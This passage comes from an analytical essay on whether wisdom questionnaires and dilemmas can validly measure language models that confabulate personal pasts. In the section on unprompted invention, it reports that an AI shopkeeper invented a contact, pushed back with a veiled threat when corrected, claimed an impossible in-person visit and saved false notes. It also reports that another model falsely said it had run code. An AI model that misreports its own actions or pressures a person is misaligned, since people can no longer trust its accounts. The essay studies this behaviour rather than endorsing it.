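3. Giving a false past to a user who is disclosing real experience deceives that user.

Chen adds that this is a failure whether or not it does further harm, just as hallucination counts as a failure without proof of harm. The study couldn't show whether invented pasts make users more dependent. Its 19 paired dialogues gave a Bayes factor of about 1.1, so the data fit either answer almost equally well.

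The first two steps hold for a model in a fresh conversation. The third is doubtful, because a speaker can say something false without deceiving anyone. A witness who misremembers the color of a car does not deceive the jury in the ordinary sense, even if they believe her. On a common view, a deceiver has to think the statement is false or intend to mislead. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, take a similar view when they test lie detection on models that generate statements "they believe to be false." They mention fictional role-play separately, as harmless.

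On that view, an invented past is not a deception until someone shows that the model represents it as false. The obvious place to look for this is the reasoning trace. Chen found inventions in the traces about as often as in the replies and concludes that nothing is hidden there. But the rates don't reveal whether the traces show an intent to mislead, and Chen doesn't break them down that way. "The user misses her mother, so I'll mention mine" suggests no such intent, while "I have no mother, but saying so would sound cold, so I'll make one up" clearly does.

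The success of the no-past instruction doesn't settle whether the model is deceiving users, either. The instruction may have led the model to use information it already had about its lack of a past, or the model may have followed it as it would have followed a ban on mentioning pets. A better test would be to ask the same model directly whether it ever had a childhood, both in a separate conversation and later in the same one. If it reliably answers no but still tells users about its mother, the charge of deception becomes much more plausible.

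In a weaker sense of the word, a stick insect deceives birds without intending to. An invented past would be deceptive in this sense if it reliably left people with a false belief and the model produced it because of that effect, for instance because training had rewarded replies that built rapport. I think this is the best version of Chen's claim. But it can't be true by construction, because it depends on facts about training and real users, and Chen studied neither.

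Whether an invented answer deceives anyone also depends on the audience. A lonely user may believe the breakup happened. A psychologist who gives a model the SWIS knows that Dana doesn't exist, so the answer can be a confabulation without deceiving her. Someone who later sees only the model's score, in a table next to human scores, is more likely to be misled.

### When nobody asked

Models have also invented parts of their past unprompted. The best-documented case is from Anthropic's *Project Vend*. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack.

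On March 31, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, but nobody by that name worked there. When an Andon employee pointed this out, the model threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services." It then claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*, in person to sign the original contract. According to Futurism, it made this claim after an Andon cofounder had written that the model seemed to have hallucinated a phone call and that Andon didn't have a main office. The next morning, Claudius told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

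In the same month, Claudius produced both a factual hallucination and a confabulation. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist, which was a false statement about the world, and it also claimed to have visited Evergreen Terrace, which was a false statement about its own past.

Claudius's instructions included the sentence "You are a digital agent," so telling a model what it is does not always prevent such claims. This doesn't contradict Chen's 1%, because telling a model that it is digital is not the same as telling it explicitly that it has no past. Anthropic says it does not understand what caused the episode.

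Claudius did have one real disagreement, with the Andon employee over Sarah, that it could have described in a wisdom test, and a transcript could show how it behaved. But its saved notes were unreliable. They described a meeting that never took place, in which Anthropic's security staff supposedly explained that someone had modified the model as an April Fool's joke. A later session that read those notes would have found the meeting listed among real events.

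The research lab Transluce reported a smaller case in 2025, in which OpenAI's model o3 claimed to have run code on a laptop. This case resembles the SWIS because the false claim was about how the model had done a task, and the SWIS items also ask what the respondent did. Both models are now old, and neither case shows how often models make such claims. But the cases do show that a model can confabulate a past during ordinary work, without a test or an emotional conversation.

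### How the tester shapes the answer

A tester has to decide how to phrase the request, which answers to accept and what to do with the rest. Each decision favors some of the four responses over others.

In *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models a self-reflection questionnaire with the instruction "Please act like a participant in this survey." The models rated statements such as "I frequently examine my feelings" from 1 to 6, and the researchers converted the ratings into a rationality score. They reason that since questionnaires are often used to assess people's rationality, they can assess models by having them respond as participants.

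But a model could take "act like a participant" as a request to play a person. If it does, its answers belong to a character, even though the score is recorded as the model's. The effect would probably be stronger with the SWIS, because a convincing participant needs to have had a recent quarrel.

A tester can instead rewrite the questionnaire for models. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) adapted a 42-item scale of psychological well-being in this way. Careful rewording may remove some of the false presuppositions from a scale about what the respondent is generally like. It can't do the same for the SWIS, because the model has no event to recall.

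Models also sometimes fail to give a number when answering questionnaires that require one. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) reports on 50 models that answered dozens of questionnaires in three conditions. In the neutral condition, 5,113 of 72,150 answers (7.1%) lacked a usable number, compared with 2,414 (3.3%) in a condition labeled "llm analog." The label suggests that models in this condition could answer in terms of whatever in their own case came closest. If so, permission to reinterpret the question roughly halved the number of answers without a usable number, though the missing numbers may have had other causes as well.

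For each questionnaire, the researchers then kept only the models that gave a valid answer to every item. Two of the 50 models remained for the COPE, a long questionnaire about how people deal with stressful events.

An answer without a number may still discuss the question. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), a study of moral dilemmas, flagged refusals and did not score them. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 118 of the 121 flagged answers discussed the question but declined to rate it numerically. Under such a rule, a model that clearly explained why it had no conflict to rate could be grouped with one that returned an error.

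How researchers handle refusals matters a great deal here. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024) found that models refused human personality questionnaires surprisingly often, and suggested that the cause might be that the questions call for introspection and self-reporting. Newer models may refuse less. Many researchers treat refusals as noise. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025), for example, used another model to detect refusals and filtered them out.

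Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) had a better reason to filter answers. In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, they tested whether models could pick out their own answers from a set, so they removed any answer that named the model or its maker, such as "I am a Claude model trained by Anthropic." Of the 300 questions sampled from each model, between 50 and 200 had usable answers from every model. In a wisdom test, a similar filter would remove many of the answers that correctly reject the premise that the model has a conflict to remember, and keep the invented quarrels.

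The alternative is to report refusals as a finding. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) does this for a study in which models answered as 627 personas. One model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, refused at least once for 107 of them, more often for personas aged 15 to 18 and for very religious ones. Dropping those cases would have removed some of the profiles the study was about.

For the SWIS, a tester could also record which of the four responses each answer was. Existing coding schemes would help. *Not What, But How* (2026) lists nine human-like cues for raters to look for in a model's answers, including personal history such as childhood memories and life events.

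The way a script sends the questions can change the outcome. If the tester leaves out the recall step and sends only the 21 items, the model may never describe a conflict, so nobody can tell what the ratings refer to. If the script sends each item in a fresh conversation, the model may in effect rate 21 different conflicts.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model takes the full SWIS 100 times. In 60 runs it responds that it has no conflict of its own to recall, and in the other 40 it invents one and scores 4.2 on average. A laboratory that discards refusals reports 4.2. A second laboratory repeats the questions until every run produces numbers. The 60 runs that began with refusals give 3 for every item, so this laboratory reports 3.48. A third tells the model at the start that it has no past and gets almost nothing to score.

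## What a score from an invented conflict can and cannot show

Take the laboratory that discarded the model's refusals and reported a score of 4.2. People average about 3, so it would be natural to conclude that the model reasons more wisely in conflicts than most people do. The argument against that conclusion goes like this:

1. Psychologists read a SWIS score as evidence of how the respondent reasoned during one conflict.
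2. It can be such evidence only if the conflict took place and the ratings depend on how the respondent reasoned in it.
3. When a model invents the conflict, there was no such reasoning for the ratings to depend on.
4. So the score is no evidence of how the model reasoned in that conflict.
5. Nobody has shown any other connection between such scores and the way models reason in real conflicts.
6. So the score gives no reason to think that the model reasons wisely in conflicts.

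Most of this follows from how the scale works, but one good study could overturn the claim that nobody has shown another connection.

If the project manager had reasoned differently in her argument, her ratings would be different too. The quarrel with Dana never happened, so the model's ratings cannot depend on what happened in it. They may still depend on the story, which the model has just written and can read in its context window. If the narrator asks Dana what she had planned, a 4 for perspective-taking is correct about the narrator, just as it is correct to say that Sherlock Holmes lived on Baker Street.

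### Hard cases

The argument would go too far if it also ruled out scores from people with ordinary, imperfect memories. Suppose the project manager wrongly remembers proposing to split the evening's work, when her colleague proposed it. Her ratings for compromise are then too high. But she also remembers that she never asked about his plans, so she ticks 2 for perspective-taking. Her score is worse evidence than an accurate one would be, but it still partly reflects what she thought at the time.

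A man with severe amnesia argued with his brother last week and remembers nothing of it. If he confabulates an argument with a neighbor instead, a psychologist can't learn anything about last week from his ratings. He is still in a better position than the model, because his brother could describe the real argument and, if he kept his older memories, the false one may be based on decades of real quarrels. In that case, a psychologist might learn a little from the false argument about how he used to treat people.

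The closest human parallel is a paid survey respondent who makes up a quarrel to avoid the effort of remembering one. Any researcher who found out would delete the answers, however thoughtful they sounded or normal the scores looked. A researcher who keeps invented answers from a model needs a reason for treating them differently.

Someone might also report a friend's quarrel as her own. The quarrel happened, and her ratings may be quite accurate, but they describe the friend. A model could similarly reproduce a quarrel from a memoir in its training text. If the memoir was honest, the score would be evidence about the person who wrote it.

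A novelist can fill in the SWIS accurately for her characters, and a wise grandmother might score 4.6 while the grandmother's vain son scores 1.4. Neither of these scores, nor their average, is the novelist's own score.

### People reconstruct their memories too

People rebuild a remembered quarrel from fragments, general knowledge and their present opinion of themselves. The recall step on the SWIS is even called event reconstruction. So a critic may argue that a person's remembered conflict is also partly made up, and that a model's invented one differs from it only in degree.

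But the argument requires that the ratings depend on an event, and a reconstruction can depend on one without being very accurate. A police sketch based on a poor witness's description may look less convincing than a sketch drawn from imagination. But if the robber had worn a beard, the witness's sketch would probably show one, while the imagined sketch would be unchanged.

The critic is right that this dependence can be very weak in people. If the project manager remembers almost nothing of the argument and ticks what she thinks she usually does, her score is poor evidence too, but that doesn't make the model's score better evidence.

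### What the story reveals about its author

A model that writes a narrator who doubts her own opinion and looks for a compromise must have some grasp of what wise behavior looks like, at least as the SWIS defines it. This is a finding about what the model knows, but the SWIS is supposed to measure the use of wise reasoning.

Two studies show that a model can describe a difficulty correctly and then carry on as if it weren't there, though neither study involved a quarrel. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) gave models two personas that they could not satisfy together. Models acknowledged the clash in 72% of responses when asked directly whether the personas were compatible, but in only 22% when doing an ordinary task under both. Another 36% of the task responses mentioned some tension without calling the instructions incompatible, and counting these makes the gap smaller. *When Personal Memory Has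 No Single Answer* (2026) similarly found that models recognized contradictions in records of a user's preferences more reliably than they acted on them, for instance by asking the question that would have settled the matter.

A researcher could avoid the distinction by claiming less. In *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of psychological testing on models, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) use "construct" to mean a systematic pattern in a model's responses, without claiming that a psychological state lies behind it. By that definition, a model's consistent score of 4.2 on invented quarrels is evidence of a construct, but the construct's name should describe the pattern, perhaps as a "tendency to write and endorse wise narrators." To call it wise reasoning, the researcher would have to show that the term refers to the same thing in models as in people, which Ye and colleagues call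 construct equivalence.

If Swartwood is right, even a score from a person's honest answer measures at most some prerequisites of practical wisdom. A score from a conflict that a model invented would then show at most that the model can describe what those prerequisites look like.

### Could the scores predict conduct anyway?

A number can predict something without measuring it. Shoe size predicts how well schoolchildren read, because older children have bigger feet and read better. Scores from invented conflicts might likewise predict how models behave in real disagreements, for example if careful training improves both the scores and the behavior.

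To test whether SWIS scores predict how models handle real disagreements, a researcher could have 40 models each share a task with a person whose goal conflicts with the model's, such as getting a larger part of a limited computing budget. Raters who had not seen the SWIS scores would judge the transcripts for the five components of wise reasoning. The researcher would then correlate those judgments with each model's average score over many invented conflicts. The SWIS scores would also have to predict the judgments better than simpler measures, such as a global self-report scale or the length of the model's replies.

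A study needs many models to estimate a correlation precisely. If a study of 11 models found a correlation of .50, the 95% confidence interval would run from about -.14 to .85, which includes zero. With 40 models it would run from about .22 to .70. Even that interval is too narrow, because models from the same developer resemble each other and so aren't fully independent cases.

The questionnaire and the disagreement also have to take place in separate conversations, because a model that can read its earlier answers may just be staying consistent with them. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models what they intended to do in specific tasks and then gave them the tasks. Within one conversation, intentions and related attitudes correlated with behavior at .40 on average in three of the four tasks, about as strongly as in people. In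 separate conversations, the correlation collapsed for most models, most sharply for sycophancy, which they tested by seeing whether a model went along with others.

Existing results make a strong relation between a model's score and its behavior unlikely. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, found an average correlation of only .09 between models' self-ratings and human ratings of their behavior. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026) provides the closest evidence on a component of wisdom. Models and human experts assessed cases of neurodevelopmental disorder and filled in an intellectual humility scale. The models averaged 41.4 and the experts 29.0, but humility was not related to the decisions in either group. The models' scores had a standard deviation of only 2,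 against 8 for the experts, so a relation among the models would have been hard to detect. Still, the models would seem much humbler than the experts from the averages alone, and nothing in their decisions supported that.

### The case from a stable character

The best argument for taking invented conflicts seriously is that developers train a model to speak as one fairly consistent character. The same weights produce that character whether the model is writing about a quarrel or having one. A very patient woman who invented a quarrel involving herself would probably write herself as patient. If an assistant's character is as stable as hers, its story is a sample of how it behaves, and it hardly matters that the events never happened.

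*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) trained ten models, with between 1.7 and 70 billion parameters, on a character's immediate first-person reactions, all written from a single core belief. When asked factual questions whose answers they knew, models trained on the reactions of someone who believes he is incapable said "I don't know" about three to six times as often as models trained on the opposite belief. So a model's first-person statements and its behaviour elsewhere can have a common cause in its training.

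This is far from enough to support the objection. The researchers compared models trained on opposite beliefs, while two commercial assistants probably differ much less in how humble they are. Saying "I don't know" to a factual question is also much easier than staying fair to an unreasonable opponent. Kocielnik and colleagues found that describing a persona in the prompt made models' self-reports more consistent across conversations, but their behavior still did not match those reports. A persona in a prompt is weaker than one instilled by training, so the two results are compatible. Together they suggest that we can't infer consistent conduct from a consistent self-description alone.

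It is also unclear whose character the story shows. The narrator who quarrels with Dana has a job and a colleague, and wants credit for her work. The model may give her a different character from the assistant's, as novelists do when they write narrators unlike themselves. It is more plausible that the story shows the assistant's character when the model invents a dispute with a user, because that narrator is at least an assistant. If it does, the narrator's conduct should stay much the same when only the circumstances of the dispute change, which researchers can test.

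### Why invention may raise the score

Some people will report a conflict that makes them look good, but they have to choose from conflicts they have had. A model can invent any conflict, including its own part in it and how it ends, and then grade the result.

The choice of event alone could change the score. Brienza and colleagues found that people reported wiser reasoning in conflicts with friends than at work, and in conflicts they considered serious. In one large group of North American respondents, men also reported wiser reasoning when the other person was a woman. A model that invents a serious falling-out with an old friend may therefore score higher than one that invents a minor dispute over a meeting room, even if both grade themselves as people would.

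Developers train assistants to be considerate and even-handed, and that training probably carries over into the narrators the assistants write. If the story ends well, the ratings for compromise will tend to be high, because the model has already written the compromise. By contrast, many of Brienza and colleagues' respondents, who recalled real conflicts, evidently saw the other side and retaliated anyway. Their SWIS scores correlated at only .24 with having tried to solve the problem together with the other person, and at -.13 with having retaliated.

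The SWIS also has no reversed items, so a model that recognizes the questionnaire can easily identify which answers look good. If it sees the items before it writes the story, it can include a scene for each one.

None of this guarantees a high score. A model that tends to write stories about learning from mistakes may invent a narrator who behaves badly for most of the quarrel and give her low ratings.

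### A calculation with made-up numbers

Suppose a tester makes three requests of a model in separate conversations. The tester first asks for a conflict the model handled well, and the model writes that it and Dana, a colleague, agreed to present their results together. The tester next asks for a conflict it handled badly, and the model writes that it went to their manager behind Dana's back. In the third conversation, the tester supplies the first story and asks the model to retell it as Dana would, then rate its own part in light of her account. In Dana's version, the model had made up its mind before she spoke.

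| Component (average rating) | Handled well | Handled badly | First quarrel as Dana tells it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others' perspectives | 4.50 | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| Change and multiple outcomes | 4.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Intellectual humility | 4.25 | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| Search for compromise or resolution | 4.80 | 1.60 | 3.40 |
| Outsider's viewpoint | 3.50 | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| **SWIS score** | **4.21** | **1.52** | **2.58** |

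The three scores average 2.77 because of the requests the tester chose, although that average looks like an unremarkable human result. If the tester had asked for two well-handled conflicts and one badly handled one, the same model would have averaged (4.21 + 4.21 + 1.52) / 3 = 3.31.

A person's scores would also differ between a quarrel she handled well and one she handled badly, and they should. She behaved differently on the two occasions, and the tester's request only determines which one she reports. Dana's version shows the contrast between real and invented quarrels more clearly. If a real colleague gave a different account of a real quarrel, at least one of the two accounts would be wrong about something, and a witness or an old email might show which. The invented quarrel never happened, so no evidence could show which of its two versions is right.

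### Checks an evaluator can run

An evaluator who already has such scores, or has to judge someone else's, can learn a lot about where they come from.

**Repeating the test in fresh sessions can show that a conflict is invented.** A person who describes her most recent conflict at work on Monday should describe the same one on Tuesday. If the model describes a quarrel with Dana in one session and with Marcus in the next, it isn't reporting a past event. But describing the same quarrel every time doesn't show that the model remembers it. That story may just be the most probable continuation, especially at a low temperature, the setting that makes the model's output less varied.

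Ratings from repeated tests within one conversation are far from independent, because earlier answers can influence later ones. Chen found a similar effect after giving some conversations a history in which the model encouraged dependence and others one in which it kept its distance. Even after the same neutral turns followed both histories, the model's stance toward the user differed by about 60 points on a 100-point scale.

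Asking the model for a conflict it handled badly is a crude test, because a low score may show only that the model follows instructions. A better test leaves the model's conduct open and varies another part of the story, such as whether Dana apologizes, how much is at stake or whether the two ever make up. If the model rates its own part higher whenever the ending is happy, the score depends on the plot. Ratings that stay the same across plots would give the stable-character objection some support.

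**The evaluator can ask for the 21 ratings before asking for the conflict.** The order should matter little for someone with a real conflict in mind. Brienza and colleagues tried something similar in one sample, asking people what they had done in the conflict before giving them the SWIS instead of after. The relations between people's reported actions and their SWIS responses held when the researchers accounted for the order. If a model gives the same ratings before writing a story, the story did not produce them. A reasoning model may invent a conflict in its trace first, so the evaluator should read the trace where it is available.

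A stricter version is to fill in the ratings at random, present them to the model as its own, and ask which conflict they describe. If the model produces a matching conflict for any set of ratings, it can make up the conflict after the ratings as easily as before them.

**Separate the stories from the ratings.** A spread of scores can come from the stories or from the grading. To tell which, the evaluator collects a number of stories and has the model rate each one several times, always in a new conversation that contains only the story and the items. The score for story *s* on rating *r* is then

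*y*<sub>sr</sub> = *μ* + *a*<sub>s</sub> + *e*<sub>sr</sub>

where *μ* is the overall mean, *a*<sub>s</sub> is how far that story's score lies from the mean, and *e*<sub>sr</sub> is the variation between ratings of the same story. With *k* ratings of each story, the evaluator estimates the variance between stories by taking the variance of the stories' average scores and subtracting 1/*k* of the variance between ratings.

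Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that the variance is 0.64 between stories and 0.04 between ratings of one story. Then 0.64 / 0.68, or 94%, of the variance comes from the stories. The model rates the same story consistently, but its score depends almost entirely on which story it wrote. If an evaluator has it rate one story 200 times, the score will be very precise for that story but can still miss the model's average by about 0.8. Rating 200 stories once each reduces the standard error to about 0.06, which gives a good estimate of how the model rates its own narrators.

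If the variance in a model's ratings between stories is close to zero, the model is predicting the ratings a sensible participant would give, regardless of the story it wrote.

The human figures provide a rough comparison. In the study where people rated two conflicts each, the standard deviation was about 0.78 and the two scores correlated at .29. So about 71% of the variance was within people, and one person's scores varied across conflicts with a standard deviation of about 0.66. That figure includes inconsistent grading, since people rated each conflict only once. A model could match it just by inventing sufficiently varied conflicts, so a match wouldn't show that the model reasons like a person.

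An evaluator can check whether a model used anything beyond its invented story to rate the narrator by having a different model read the story and give its own ratings. A person who rates herself in a real quarrel knows things she didn't write down, so a stranger who reads her account should disagree with her about some of the items. If the second model's ratings agree with the first model's as closely as the first model's repeated ratings agree with each other, the first model probably relied only on the text.

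## Whether hypothetical dilemmas measure the same thing

A tester can avoid invented conflicts by giving the model a conflict to think about. Igor Grossmann's group has long done this with people, using letters to Dear Abby, an American newspaper advice column. *Wisdom in Context* (Grossmann, 2017) reproduces one from a woman whose husband, Ralph, has a brother, Curt, and a sister, Dawn. The siblings' parents died six years ago and never had a headstone. Dawn has now ordered an expensive one without consulting her brothers and wants them to pay their share. The woman thinks they shouldn't have to, but she expects endless complaints if they refuse.

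An interviewer asks the respondent what will happen next in the hypothetical dilemma, why, and what the family should do. Coders then rate the answers for intellectual humility and other components of wise reasoning. A model can answer these questions without claiming to remember a personal experience. But the task differs from the SWIS in other ways too, so a good answer may not be evidence of the same thing.

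### What a dilemma changes

Of the five conditions that a SWIS score has to meet, a dilemma can give up three:

- If the event is fictional, it no longer has to have happened.
- If the conflict is someone else's, the respondent doesn't have to be a party to it.
- If she does her reasoning during the test, she needs no memory of earlier reasoning.

A person answering a hypothetical dilemma still has to reason, though about a problem on the page rather than in the middle of a quarrel. For the test to measure that reasoning, her score has to depend on it. When raters score what she says, her score also depends on how much of her thinking she puts into words.

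| Task | Did the event happen? | Is the respondent a party? | When does she reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWIS | Yes | Yes | During the quarrel, weeks or months ago |
| Summary of a foreign crisis | Yes | No | During the test |
| Letter to Dear Abby | Yes, to the writer | No | During the test |
| "Imagine that your partner was unfaithful" | No | Only in imagination | During the test |
| Berlin problem about the fifteen-year-old | No | No | During the test |

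Because a model has no past to recall, the test has to use a present conflict instead of a remembered one. That conflict could still be a real dispute that involves the model. Most of the available dilemmas also make the conflict fictional or give it to somebody else, and those changes need a separate justification.

### The Crimea test

The closest human comparison comes from Brienza and colleagues. In March 2014, just after the Crimean referendum, they had 240 American adults read a summary of the conflict in Ukraine. The participants wrote how they thought it might unfold, why, and what someone should do about it. Then they rated their own reasoning during the task on a version of the 21 SWIS items. They also filled in the ordinary SWIS about a conflict with a friend. Two raters who did not know the researchers' hypotheses scored the written answers from 0 to 2 on each of five aspects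 of wise reasoning.

This format doesn't require respondents to recall a past event, because they rate what they did in the last few minutes. A model that took the test in one conversation would still have its written answers in its context window when it rated them.

People's ratings for the Crimea conflict correlated at .44 with their ratings for the personal conflict. In another sample, ratings for two of a person's own conflicts correlated at .29. The higher correlation may not mean that the Crimea version measures much the same thing as the SWIS, because each participant filled in nearly the same scale twice, and someone who rates herself generously will probably do so both times.

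The raters' scores don't reflect that habit, and people's ratings of their own reasoning about Ukraine predicted those scores only weakly (*B* = .19, among 202 people). Both scores have a standard deviation of about 1, so people who rated their reasoning one standard deviation above average scored, on average, less than a fifth of a standard deviation higher with the raters. Disagreement between the raters can't explain much of this weak relationship, since their reliability on the different aspects ranged from .71 to .79.

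If the raters were good judges, people judged their own reasoning poorly even when they had just finished it, so removing the need for memory doesn't make self-ratings accurate. A tester who gives a model a dilemma should therefore have raters score the model's answer instead of relying on its self-ratings.

The Crimea version also leaves out much of what a personal conflict involves. The American participants, who were paid fifty cents for the survey, had no home in Crimea to lose and no opponent arguing with them. The raters did not score the outsider's viewpoint, because the participants were already outsiders. The self-ratings kept the four items on that viewpoint, so one of the five components in the self-rated score was about a stance the task had already given participants.

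### Solomon's paradox

That stance matters because people seem to reason better with it. In *Exploring Solomon's Paradox*, Grossmann and Kross (2014) define the paradox as the tendency to reason more wisely about other people's problems than about one's own. They ran three experiments with 693 people in all.

In the first, 104 University of Michigan students in romantic relationships listened to recorded instructions. Half imagined that their partner had admitted having sex with a close friend of theirs, and the other half imagined the same thing happening to their best friend. They then rated how important it was to know more about the circumstances and to search for a compromise, and how much they had considered the other people involved. They also listed ways the relationship might develop, and judges counted these. Students who thought about their friend's relationship scored about 1.1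 standard deviations higher than those who thought about their own, a very large difference for an experiment of this kind.

In the second experiment, Grossmann and Kross asked 120 students to imagine the same infidelity, and also varied the point of view. Some students had to use "I" and "me" as they tried to understand the feelings involved. Others had to use names and third-person pronouns, which Grossmann and Kross call self-distancing. A student called Emma, for example, would ask herself why Emma was feeling this way. The third experiment used the same design with 469 American adults, aged 20 to 40 or 60 to 80, and a story about a friend or relative who betrays someone's trust.

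This table gives the share of the variance in wise reasoning that each difference accounts for (partial eta squared):

| Comparison | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Friend's problem against own problem in the first person | 12% | 5% |
| Own problem in the third person against own problem in the first person | 6% | 1.5% |
| Friend's problem against own problem in the third person | 0.4% | 0.7% |

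Self-distancing clearly reduced the gap, but Grossmann and Kross say in their subtitle that it "eliminates" the gap, which is more than the data can support. Among the adults, the remaining difference was close to statistical significance (*p* = .071). When the researchers pooled the student and adult samples, they estimated the remaining gap at 0.15 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from -0.98 to 1.28. That interval is too wide to show whether any gap remains, since it includes gaps of nearly a full standard deviation in either direction.

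A lower score also may not always mean less wisdom. A student who says she would not look for a compromise with a partner who slept with her friend loses points, but she may be right. Recommending compromise to a friend is easier because one doesn't have to live with the result. Swartwood's objection applies here too, since a reasonable refusal could be scored as egocentrism. It applies less to the other components, since even someone determined to leave can admit that she doesn't know the whole story.

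Every participant in these experiments imagined the conflict. *The Wisdom in Virtue* (2017) reports two studies in which 623 people instead recalled a conflict that had happened to them or to a friend, and rated how much wise-reasoning strategies could help resolve it. They endorsed the strategies more strongly for a friend's conflict than for their own. So the effect isn't limited to imagined infidelity, though participants rated what would help rather than what they had done. A later experiment by Wentao Xu, Kaili Zhang and Fengyan Wang had 399 people consider trouble in either their own relationship or a friend's. According to PsyPost's *New study examines the psychological mechanisms underlying Solomon's paradox*, the researchers list the small size of the key effects as a limitation.

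Judging by these studies together, being involved in a conflict probably makes wise reasoning harder for people, though how much harder varies a lot from study to study.

### An easier test, or a different one?

If being involved in a conflict makes it harder to reason about, a dilemma about strangers tests an easier skill. Someone who is fair and humble about Dawn's headstone may be neither if Dawn is her own sister. For that reason alone, a model's high score on the Dear Abby letters doesn't show that it would reason equally well in a dispute of its own.

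But an easier test can still be useful, because for many purposes what matters is whether it puts people in the right order. The people who run fastest on a flat track will mostly be fastest uphill too, even though the track is easier.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Anna averages 4.0 on strangers' dilemmas and Ben averages 3.6. If both lose a full point when the conflict is their own, they drop to 3.0 and 2.6, and Anna still scores higher, as she did on the dilemmas. If Ben loses only 0.2 while Anna still loses a full point, he scores 3.4 and overtakes her. So a dilemma can stand in for a personal conflict if involvement lowers everyone's score by about the same amount, but it becomes unreliable if some people lose much more than others.

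Grossmann and Kross's experiments can't show which of these is true, because each participant reasoned about either their own problem or a friend's, never both. Other evidence suggests that some people's reasoning suffers more than others' when the problem is their own. In *The Wisdom in Virtue*, the difference in how strongly people endorsed wise strategies for their own and other people's conflicts depended on how much they said they pursued personal ideals and contributed to others. Those who scored high on this endorsed the strategies about as strongly for both.

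Findings on age also suggest that hypothetical and personal dilemmas measure different things. In earlier research by Grossmann's group, older adults reasoned more wisely than younger ones about conflicts between strangers. In the third experiment by Grossmann and Kross, age made practically no difference, whether people thought about their own problem or that of a friend or relative. Older adults would therefore score higher than younger ones on a test of strangers' dilemmas but not on a test of personal ones. This comparison is suggestive at best, because it draws on separate studies that used different stories and recruited people in different ways.

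Grossmann and Kross offer an explanation that may also apply to models. Older people have seen more conflicts and know better how they usually turn out. People use this general knowledge when they judge strangers, about whom they know little else, but tend to neglect it when they know the people involved. A language model has been trained on descriptions of far more conflicts than any seventy-year-old has seen. If general knowledge about conflicts helps with strangers' dilemmas, a model could do very well on them for that reason alone, and the score would be weak evidence of how it handles a conflict in which it has a side.

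Distance from a problem doesn't always help, however. Grossmann reviews studies in which younger adults reasoned more wisely about a young protagonist and older adults about an old one, although the problem was otherwise the same. Experience with a kind of situation seems to help people reason about it, even if having a stake in the outcome makes that harder. A tester can match a dilemma to a person's age, but a model has no stage of life to match. The nearest equivalent is probably a dilemma about an assistant's work.

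### Hypothetical choices and real ones

In a 2012 study of moral decisions, Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues had people choose between keeping money and sparing another person painful electric shocks. People kept more of the money when they believed the choice was real than when they only imagined it. The imagined choices came closer to the real ones when participants got more detail about the situation.

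In 2018 Dries Bostyn and colleagues built a real version of the trolley problem, in which someone can save five by harming one. Participants saw two cages of mice and learned that the five mice in one cage would get a painful shock unless they pressed a button, which would send the shock to the single mouse in the other. The shocks were fake, but the participants did not know that. People were about twice as likely to leave the button alone when the choice was hypothetical. Their answers to a set of standard dilemmas did not predict whether they pressed the button, but did predict some of what they thought and felt about the decision.

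People behaved worse with money at stake than they did in the hypothetical version, but with the mice they were more willing to act to reduce the total harm than they were in the hypothetical version. Because the difference isn't always in the same direction, a tester can't correct a hypothetical score by subtracting a standard amount.

In reply to the mouse experiment, Dillon Plunkett and Joshua Greene argued that researchers use trolley dilemmas mainly to find out how people think, and that predicting choices was never what these dilemmas do best. This is a good reply for anyone who studies moral thinking. It also helps defend wisdom dilemmas, since raters score the reasoning and not the decision. But developers who want wiser models usually want to know what the models will do, so for them the failure to predict choices remains a serious problem.

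Neither experiment measured wise reasoning. In the first, people decided over a series of trials how much money to keep, and in the second they decided once whether to press a button. A family dispute over a headstone takes weeks and gives people time to change their minds, so the gap between what they say they would do and what they do could be smaller or larger. The lesson about detail is probably the most practical, because testers can apply it when writing the dilemmas.

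### Writing dilemmas for machines

In their proposal for a wisdom benchmark, Johnson and colleagues first ask for detailed problems. What is wise depends on the circumstances, so a two-line problem gives a respondent too little information to show wisdom. They also want evaluators to judge the reasoning that led to an answer as well as the answer itself.

Existing tests of metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, mostly fail the first requirement. They check whether a model's confidence is calibrated, meaning that answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right about 80% of the time. Such tests are easy to score, and psychologists have good methods for them that work even with animals. But they need questions with correct answers, and no one can look up the answer to the headstone dispute.

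Johnson and colleagues then consider how researchers have built benchmarks for other complicated abilities. Some collect tasks from published psychology experiments. Those tasks are probably in the models' training data, so the researchers have to replace the content while keeping the structure. Even then, most of the tasks provide little context and record only the outcome. Other researchers have experts judge the quality of a model's output. This works better for assessing reasoning, but researchers have to turn the judgments into numbers to compare models.

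Their proposal combines the two. It starts from the dilemmas psychologists already use to measure wise reasoning in people and gives models new, detailed variants of them. Human raters score the answers on criteria fixed in advance. Other models may do the scoring if their scores agree with the human ones.

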